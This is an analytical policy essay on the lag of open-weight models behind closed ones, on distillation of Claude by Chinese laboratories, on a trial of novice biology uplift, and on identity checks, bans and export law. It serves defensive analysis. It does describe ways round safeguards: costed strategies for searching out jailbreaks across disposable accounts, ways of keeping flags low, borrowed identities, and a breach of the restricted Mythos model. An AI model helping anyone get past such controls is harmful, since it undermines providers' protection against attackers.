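| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open-weight models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
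| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The October figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened, because Epoch and AISI use different tests. A wider gap would make sense, though, because two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI also warned that its July figure was not a prediction of how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

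All these estimates could be too high or too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the gap that Epoch put at four months could be closer to eight. Tests could also overstate the gap, according to the post, because testers often reach open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. AISI didn't use the developers' own services either, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models.

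A lag in months also doesn't measure how much more an attacker could do with the better model. The best evidence on that is a joint test by AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The leading American models, with their system-level safeguards switched off, gained full control of the target in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

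Kimi K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest public closed model succeeds in six or seven. An attacker using Kimi K3 would need about ten attempts for each success instead of one or two. The extra attempts hardly matter in a simulation with no defenders, but in a real network the nine failures might set off alarms.

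So safeguards on the best American models still withhold the valuable ability to turn difficult flaws into complete exploits. But they can no longer prevent AI-run attacks on small, poorly defended networks, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run a model that sometimes succeeds at one.

### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the gap a "preparation time". Organisations with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. This works only if the closed models' safeguards hold in the meantime, because an attacker who can jailbreak the best model on the day of its release doesn't have to wait for an open-weight one. Safeguards therefore delay attackers, but only until a similar open-weight model is available.

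Defenders also have to install fixes before open-weight models catch up. Suppose a closed model finds a software flaw in January, the software's maker publishes a fix in March, and a hospital installs it in October. If open-weight models are six months behind, an attacker can use one to find the same flaw in July and has three months to exploit it at the hospital.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. GLM-5.3 therefore didn't need to match the best closed models at finding flaws. For software like this, shipping updates faster may protect users more than extending the closed models' lead by another month.

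Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument is more convincing for a technology company with its own security engineers than for a hospital.

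### Why the estimates don't cover biology

AISI tested only hacking and says its results can't be extended to other abilities. Epoch's index measures general ability, so a model could match its rivals on the index through mathematics and programming but be worse or better than them at solving problems in a laboratory.

Existing biology tests don't show how large the gap is. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the hardest part of GPQA, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. But all five models in the comparison scored between 90% and 96%, so the test is too easy to separate them. It is also multiple choice, so it doesn't measure how well a model helps with the practical problems a terrorist is more likely to face, such as a culture dying for no obvious reason.

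CAISI also asked the models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so a long, confident, wrong answer would count as detailed. The test is good evidence that GLM-5.2 has weaker biology safeguards, but it provides little evidence of how useful the model's answers would be to an attacker.

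Even if the lag in biology were also four to seven months, it would help defenders less. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but developing a vaccine and producing enough of it usually takes much longer.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation could shorten the lag. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists several ways to use a stronger model, the teacher, to train another, the student. The teacher can invent training problems with solutions, write out its reasoning step by step, or remove errors from data the developer already has. It can also grade the student's attempts, so the student learns which approaches work.

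A distilled model doesn't include the original model's classifiers, which stay on the provider's servers. Its developer can also leave refusals out of the training data, so the model need not learn them. Anthropic therefore considers distilled models unlikely to keep its safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo of 23 April 2026 that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to ASIS International.

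Both descriptions overstate how much distillation matters. The student model's developer can add its own refusal training, and GLM-5.2 shows that Chinese developers do train models to refuse some requests. If the developer then publishes the model's parameters, anyone can remove that training, whether or not the developer used distillation.

The teacher's safeguards may also limit what the student learns. The Decoder suggests this is why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked the most dangerous ones, leaving few examples of advanced hacking to learn from. This is plausible, but the test results show only that Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits, not why. Moonshot may have cared more about other skills.

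If The Decoder is right, classifiers keep some dangerous abilities out of later open-weight models, as well as stopping individual attackers. But they can't keep out general programming skill, which is useful for hacking, because a distiller can acquire it through harmless requests.

### The accusations and the replies

In its first detailed accusations, on 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax generated over 13 million of them, mostly about programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek generated only about 150,000 exchanges, and used some of them to have Claude grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive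 ones to suit Chinese censorship.

Distillation is also a routine technique, and Anthropic calls it legitimate when a company distils its own models. Fortune (2026) therefore asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic complains that the laboratories broke its terms and regional restrictions, using relays among other means.

In Kratsios's memo, the White House adopted the accusation. CNAS quotes the memo as finding "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren, a cybersecurity analyst, is unimpressed that the memo offered only to "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable.

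Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba began an even larger campaign one day before the memo. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, it said that almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the campaign focused on software engineering and on long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

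Such a campaign is hard to spot partly because each account sends few messages. Over 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 640,000 a day, or 26 per account. A programmer could easily send that many, so Anthropic would have to notice what the accounts had in common.

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. Moonshot had little time to do this. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 later that month. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but it's hard to see how they could account for most of Kimi K3's ability. If Moonshot did distil Claude on a large scale, it more likely used older Claude models.

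Moonshot denied the accusation and credited its own innovations, according to Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. China's government also rejects the American accusations as an attempt at AI "hegemonism" and argues that American companies do similar things. Alibaba didn't immediately respond when reporters asked about Anthropic's letter.

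Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic holds the account records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these laboratories and supports export controls on advanced chips. It argues that much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation and therefore isn't evidence that the controls have failed. Its counts of the laboratories' requests may still be right, but its claims about how much the laboratories gained deserve more doubt.

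### Military research

For its report on Chinese military researchers, published at the end of July, Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents, including over 60 that Sunny Cheung had analysed for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. In one case, researchers in a unit of the People's Liberation Army used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, and the trained model could run entirely inside military networks.

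This shows why a military might want to distill a model even if it could buy access through a relay. Using a relay would expose its secrets to the relay operator and the American provider, while the military could keep them in-house with a distilled model. The requests needed to make that model can also be harmless.

Other examples are less relevant to closed models. Researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, but the report doesn't connect that model to an American company. Another team used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic replied that it doesn't sell Claude in China and monitors for violations. OpenAI and the Chinese military didn't respond to Reuters.

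Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, says the papers lag behind the research by one to two years and so show the minimum that China can do now. That is reasonable, but some of his examples don't support his case. He presents one paper as an attempt to hide distillation from the owner of the teacher model. Judging by its title and his footnote, the paper is about using distillation to plant a hidden flaw in a model that several parties train together. The papers are good evidence that military researchers want to distil American models, but they don't show that doing so has produced a powerful weapon.

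### How much does distillation contribute?

CNAS makes the strongest case that distillation matters. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic described in its February accusations contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its reasoning model R1. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed that figure "by orders of magnitude".

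A third would actually be about 8 to 21 times as much, closer to one order of magnitude. The laboratories also didn't take equal shares. If exchanges were equally long on average, Lambert's estimate gives these totals:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 |
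| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 |

The comparison is therefore impressive for MiniMax and weak for DeepSeek. But the number of tokens is only a rough guide to their value, since a few well-chosen grades or solutions may teach a model more than a huge number of routine answers. Anthropic can also count only the campaigns it detected. As Uren points out, relays sell logs of their customers' conversations, so a laboratory can buy Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests.

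CNAS also argues that the companies are skilled and their market is very competitive, so their investment in distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. The investment is a good reason to think distillation helps, but a company would also invest for a small improvement if the answers were cheap enough.

Some Chinese models have even identified themselves as American ones. Cheung describes a study, led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave its name as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers may come from distillation, but they may also come from training on the public web, which is full of text written by ChatGPT and Claude. They therefore can't show how much a model learned from either source.

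CNAS admits that nobody can measure the effect of distillation directly. A researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would require the Chinese developer's original model and training data as well as hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well in programming and science and worse on abstract puzzles. We would expect this pattern if their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract, but also if they had spent limited resources on the skills that sell.

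Others see a smaller role for distillation. Cheung is alarmed by its military uses but calls its role in Chinese AI "not decisive". Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected abilities and leaves the student model weaker than its teacher. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Politico's newsletter *The AI arms race’s sneakiest tactic* (April 2026) covered a debate in Washington over whether distillation is a major national security threat or a manageable technical problem.

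Distillation probably shortens the lag between closed and open-weight models, but nobody knows whether by weeks or by many months. Selling to a relay's harmless-looking customers can weaken protection even against attackers who never use Claude, because some of those customers may be using its outputs to train the open-weight model that the attackers will download.

### What a novice gains in the laboratory

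Safeguards also achieve little if the model they protect is no more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

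The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had switched off their safety classifiers, so the trial approximates what a novice could have gained after getting past them.

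Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. That difference is far too small to conclude that the models made people worse at the tasks.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimate that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes no benefit.

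The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete them. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The result is good evidence against the very large benefit the researchers had expected, but not against a moderate one.

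The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was limited. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

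A trained biologist might benefit more, because he could spot the mistakes and ask better questions. AISI has found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work on its tests, but Hong and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that this ability helps novices do the work themselves. The trial left out other obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but he might also have much longer than eight weeks.

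The trial's results don't measure what current models can do. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, became available only in the last weeks of the trial, and closed models have improved a lot since. By April 2026 anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's general index. If the two are also similar in biology, which nobody has shown, the trial is a better guide to the help a novice can get from a downloadable model than to the help that Fable 5's safeguards block.

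A new trial could measure that directly by giving one group the internet, another the best open-weight model and a third the best closed model without its classifiers. The difference between the last two groups would show how much extra help the classifiers can block. The trial would need to be much larger than the first. If 6% of one group finished the core tasks and 12% of another, researchers would need nearly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

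## Can identity checks, vetted access and law close the gaps?

A provider can keep a model's most dangerous help from attackers only if it has some control over who gets an account. Since 2025, providers have asked more questions about who owns their corporate customers and who is behind each account, and have limited their riskiest functions to vetted customers. The US government has also begun to intervene.

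### Who may buy

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 excludes a business if companies from China or another unsupported region own more than half of it, directly or indirectly. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. The Beijing company's economic share of the Dublin firm is 36%, but it can outvote the other owners at both levels. According to the AFP report in Dawn, Anthropic wants to exclude businesses that are controlled from such regions through ownership, so the rule should cover the Dublin firm. A firm with a 45% Chinese owner is under the threshold, even if a side agreement gives that owner the deciding vote.

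OpenAI and Google are less strict. Both have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely tied to the Chinese military, but that list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases. American export law doesn't stop the subsidiaries from buying AI services. Google allows sales in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that ban distillation. OpenAI restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce its protections.

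It isn't obvious which approach is safer. OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in the summer of 2026 because it suspected distillation. A customer who signs up under its own name is easier to watch and cut off, whereas Anthropic says it had to trace Alibaba's operators through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. But a subsidiary with a proper contract can collect many harmless-looking answers before anyone becomes suspicious. If Anthropic's accusation is right, its rule didn't stop a determined company. The rule probably has more effect on companies that obey contracts, which are also the least likely to misuse the model.

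### Borrowed faces

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026. It said the checks were meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. An outside company, Persona Identities, compares a photo ID with a live selfie, which Anthropic says usually takes less than five minutes. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identity this thoroughly, but she says she still uses it in mainland China without having triggered a check.

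Face checks can enforce bans better than phone checks because a person has only one face. If the provider keeps a record of whom it has banned, every replacement account needs another person or a convincing fake of one.

People now sell ways to get past identity checks. Criminals already use AI to forge documents and imitate faces in remote checks. Qian also describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to pass the checks in person. Her evidence for this comes from informal conversations and desk research, so it gives little indication of how common the practice is. She points to an earlier market around Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

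People who lend their faces for identity checks may not understand the risk they are taking. A buyer can use the same face and documents to open a fraudulent bank account, invent an employment record or make a deepfake, and the police will then look for the person in the photograph. Qian presents these as possibilities, not as cases she has traced to Claude accounts. Even so, a provider that relies on identity checks should take this harm into account, because stricter checks increase the demand for people to lend their faces.

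### What bans cost an attacker

Bans and identity checks work together, and a simple model shows how. All the numbers in it are invented. Let F be the number of flags an attacker triggers while he looks for a working jailbreak, k the number of flags after which the provider closes an account, and c the price of a replacement. He needs F/k accounts, so the search costs him

cost = c × F / k

on top of the tokens. If the search triggers 2,000 flags and the provider closes an account after 20, he needs 100 accounts.

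| Provider closes an account after | Accounts needed | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flags | 100 | $500 | $10,000 |
| 5 flags | 400 | $2,000 | $40,000 |

Closing accounts four times as fast makes the search four times as expensive, and making accounts cost 20 times as much makes it 20 times as expensive. Doing both raises the cost 80-fold, to $40,000. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has less than $30,000, could afford every search except that one, and a state service could afford them all. Closing accounts faster also delays the attacker. If his supplier can deliver ten accounts a day, 100 accounts take ten days and 400 take 40.

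Banning accounts after only a few flags also shuts out innocent customers. Suppose a customer sends 600 harmless requests a month and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of them, or 3.6 a year. If false alarms occur at random and flags never expire, a ban at 20 flags would close almost no such accounts within a year, but a ban at five would close about 29% of them.

The provider could let flags expire at the end of each month. An innocent customer would then have about a one in 60,000 chance of getting five flags in a month. But an attacker who stops at four flags a month on each account would never lose an account. With 100 accounts, he could finish the search in five months for the original $500.

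Selective identity checks also add less to an attacker's costs than the table suggests. Suppose an attacker needs 100 accounts, and an unverified account costs $5 while one with a borrowed identity costs $100. If the provider checks one new account in ten at random, the attacker can abandon the accounts it checks and buy others. He would buy about 111 unverified accounts for about $556, instead of paying $10,000 for 100 accounts with borrowed identities.

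It makes more sense to check accounts that have attracted suspicion. If the provider demands ID at the fifth flag, the attacker will probably drop each account at that point and pay $2,000 for 400 unverified accounts, since verified ones would cost him $10,000. The check therefore costs him the same as a ban after five flags would, but the 29% of innocent customers who reach five flags can show a passport and keep using the service.

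#### When accounts are linked, shared or stolen

The formula treats every account as separate. Suppose instead that the attacker buys accounts in batches of 25 that share a payment method, and the provider notices. The provider adds up the flags across each batch and closes all 25 accounts when the total reaches 20. The attacker now needs 2,500 accounts, which cost $12,500 at $5 each. In this example, linking accounts raises the attacker's costs more than increasing the price of each account to $100 would.

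Anthropic used shared payment methods as evidence of links between accounts in one of the distillation campaigns it exposed in February 2026. But students in one university department may also share a network and a credit card, so a provider that closed all their accounts because of one offender would punish students who had done nothing wrong.

A relay spreads the cost of an attacker's banned accounts across all its customers. If it has 1,000 customers and replaces 100 banned accounts at $5 each, the loss comes to 50 cents per customer. The attacker may notice only a slightly higher price, unless the operator works out who is causing the bans and drops him.

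An attacker using a stolen account may pay nothing, and closing the account punishes the victim. A limit of 20 flags is also useless for a large business. A business with 5,000 employees who each send 600 requests a month would produce about 1,500 false alarms a month, which could easily hide a thief's flags. The provider has to track individual users within the business, or get the business to do so.

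That is harder if the provider has agreed to keep none of the business's data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still monitor such customers automatically.

The model's weakest assumption is that an attacker would trigger 2,000 flags. An attacker who buys a finished jailbreak might trigger only 40 while learning to use it. At 20 flags per account, he would need two accounts, and it would hardly matter whether each cost $5 or $100.

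### Access for approved defenders

Providers can also withhold the most dangerous functions from ordinary accounts. Anthropic did this with the first Claude Mythos model in April 2026, offering it only to selected partners such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco under its Project Glasswing programme. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used Mythos to find and fix more than 270 vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

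Access to its successor, Mythos 5, soon depended on the US government as well as Anthropic. Even in July, after Washington had lifted the June export order, only approved American institutions could get it, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A bank in Frankfurt therefore could not, however good its security team was.

OpenAI also reduces GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards only for its most closely vetted customers, those in the Red tier of its Daybreak programme. Ordinary customers of Astra, or of Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, get most of the model's general abilities but less help with hacking.

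Some of the people who lose that help are defenders. For example, a small hospital's only security engineer might suspect a flaw in the software of an old scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The hospital has never had the source code. The engineer most needs help searching the compiled program for flaws and writing an exploit to show whether a flaw is dangerous, but Fable 5.1 is not allowed to do either. The hospital can apply for vetted access, but it may lack the staff that a large software company has to prepare an application.

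Vetted access can protect people who never receive it. When Mozilla fixes bugs in Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits. Giving the model to the makers of widely used software first is therefore a sensible way to ration it. This doesn't help a hospital with a scanner its maker no longer supports, or a company that wrote its own payroll system. They can still use older models, which Tom's Hardware says can find many of the same bugs, though more slowly.

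### Has anyone reached a restricted model?

In April 2026 some people outside the programme gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Bloomberg reported that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had used it from the day Anthropic announced it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* explains that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group combined this person's credentials with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

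The group gave Mythos harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. According to Tom's Hardware, it did so to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Because the tasks were harmless, the case doesn't show whether classifiers would have stopped an attack. It does show that vetting an organisation isn't enough if its suppliers' staff can also get in. Anthropic was investigating at the time and had found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or that anyone had compromised Anthropic's own systems. The Decoder and Tom's Hardware both rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

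In June, the day after the export order, the news site Semafor reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The article cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter. It was unclear which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out.

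The claim would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. But Anthropic told Semafor that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. According to Albergotti's summary, David Sacks's public explanation that weekend was about the jailbreak.

It's also unclear which model the source meant. Albergotti describes Mythos as a model launched in April, while Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) applies the claim to Mythos 5, which had been out for only three days when the order came. The Examiner rightly adds "if confirmed". Semafor doesn't connect the suspected Chinese group with the Discord group. The April breach is reasonably well established, but the Chinese one is still a suspicion from a single source.

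A breach like April's would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary relay account, because the attacker would reach a model with fewer safeguards and might not need a jailbreak. But that access is harder to sell in bulk. A provider with 100 approved customers can examine each one's traffic closely, which it can't do for millions of subscribers, and it would soon notice a reseller advertising Mythos.

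### What the law can reach

Feldman and his co-authors call the resale of American models to China illegal and argue in Lawfare that the US government already has the tools to go after the resellers. Whether a reseller has committed a crime depends on what he did. Selling access from stolen cards or keys is fraud or theft under laws that aren't specific to AI, while sharing a paid subscription certainly breaks a contract but may not be a crime.

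Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139 shows both the use and the limits of existing law. The alleged developers it named include one in Britain, which has an extradition treaty with the United States, and one in Iran, which doesn't. Similar evidence could therefore lead to an arrest in Britain but not in Iran. A civil suit can still expose people and disrupt their business, even if the plaintiff collects no money.

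Relay operators in China are mostly out of reach of American courts. Unregistered relays also break Chinese rules, but according to Qian, the Chinese government isn't especially motivated to stop its developers from using American models. It is therefore unlikely to prioritize action against the resellers who serve those developers.

The businesses that supply relays may be easier to reach. DT Next reports that resellers' use of foreign shell companies is hard to track because it happens outside China. But a shell company in the United States is a much better target for an American prosecutor than a server operator in Beijing, if someone can work out who is behind it. The same is true of American start-ups and brokers that sell unused credit. Pursuing them could also raise the price of accounts for many relays at once.

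#### Sanctions and export controls

Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes measures the US government could take against Chinese companies that distil American models. It could put them on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending them American technology. The president could also issue a new sanctions order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The journal recommends escalating in phases to give companies a chance to change their behaviour.

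These measures could hurt a large company that needs American chips or foreign investors. They would do much less to a relay operator who takes yuan, has no assets abroad and can reopen under another name. Sanctions on the relay's largest customer might not affect an attacker who buys from the same relay. The proposals are therefore better suited to stopping distillation than to stopping resale in general.

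Export controls on the models themselves look more direct, but their legal basis is uncertain. The June order reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules against exports for military intelligence. The government issued it as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence, and never published it in the Federal Register. Such a letter can bind Anthropic, but it is hard to see how it could bind a reseller who never received it.

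It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model on an American server counts as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that an individual answer clearly reaches the user, so an answer containing controlled technology might be an export. But the June letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has said that potential access alone isn't a "release" of technology. If the essay is right, a relay that forwards ordinary coding questions may not be breaking export law. The essay also considers whether Commerce could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items.

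Enforcement has so far depended heavily on the companies. After Commerce lifted the June order, the government again let providers decide which customers were a security risk, according to the Atlantic Council. In July, after speculation about how Moonshot had trained Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and said sanctions were possible. Uren had already predicted that America wouldn't beat what he calls the distillation ecosystem. He may be right about distillation, which needs only harmless-looking answers. The law has a better chance against the trade in stolen accounts, because victims are willing to complain and police in many countries recognise the crime.

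### What the controls cost everyone else

Identity checks require honest customers to hand over data that they can't change if it leaks. Persona's templates of facial geometry count as biometric data, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's privacy policy has covered such checks for free and paid consumer accounts since July 2026. In *Identity verification*, Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who a customer is.

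That answers the worry that Anthropic might train a model on people's faces, but not the worry that someone might steal the images. The hackers who broke into Mercor reportedly took about four terabytes of data, including personal information about people it had recruited for AI work. Mercor may have been less careful than Persona, but the breach shows that thieves target AI companies' contractors. A provider can limit the damage by checking fewer people and deleting the images soon afterwards.

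People also ask chatbots about their health, their marriage or their government, and some will stop if their account is linked to their legal name. This is another reason to require ID only after an account has been flagged repeatedly or for access to dangerous functions.

Ownership rules exclude people because of who owns their employer. An engineer at a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner can't use Claude at work, even if her office has no contact with the Chinese military. Anthropic's concern about government pressure on such companies is serious if the subsidiary designs drones, but weak if it writes software for car radios. OpenAI's case-by-case approach is fairer to these companies, but it requires OpenAI to judge each one correctly.

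Customers who can't or won't pass a check may go elsewhere. Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. That figure doesn't measure how many customers American restrictions have driven away, because price explains at least part of it and OpenRouter's users aren't typical of all customers. But the restrictions give foreign businesses a reason to prefer models they can download and the US government can't switch off. At the G7 summit in June, French President Macron warned that such an off switch would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

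Attackers can also switch to open-weight models, so strict checks are easiest to justify for help that only the best closed models can give, such as writing difficult exploits. Few honest customers would then have to show a passport, and a borrowed identity alone shouldn't be enough to get access.
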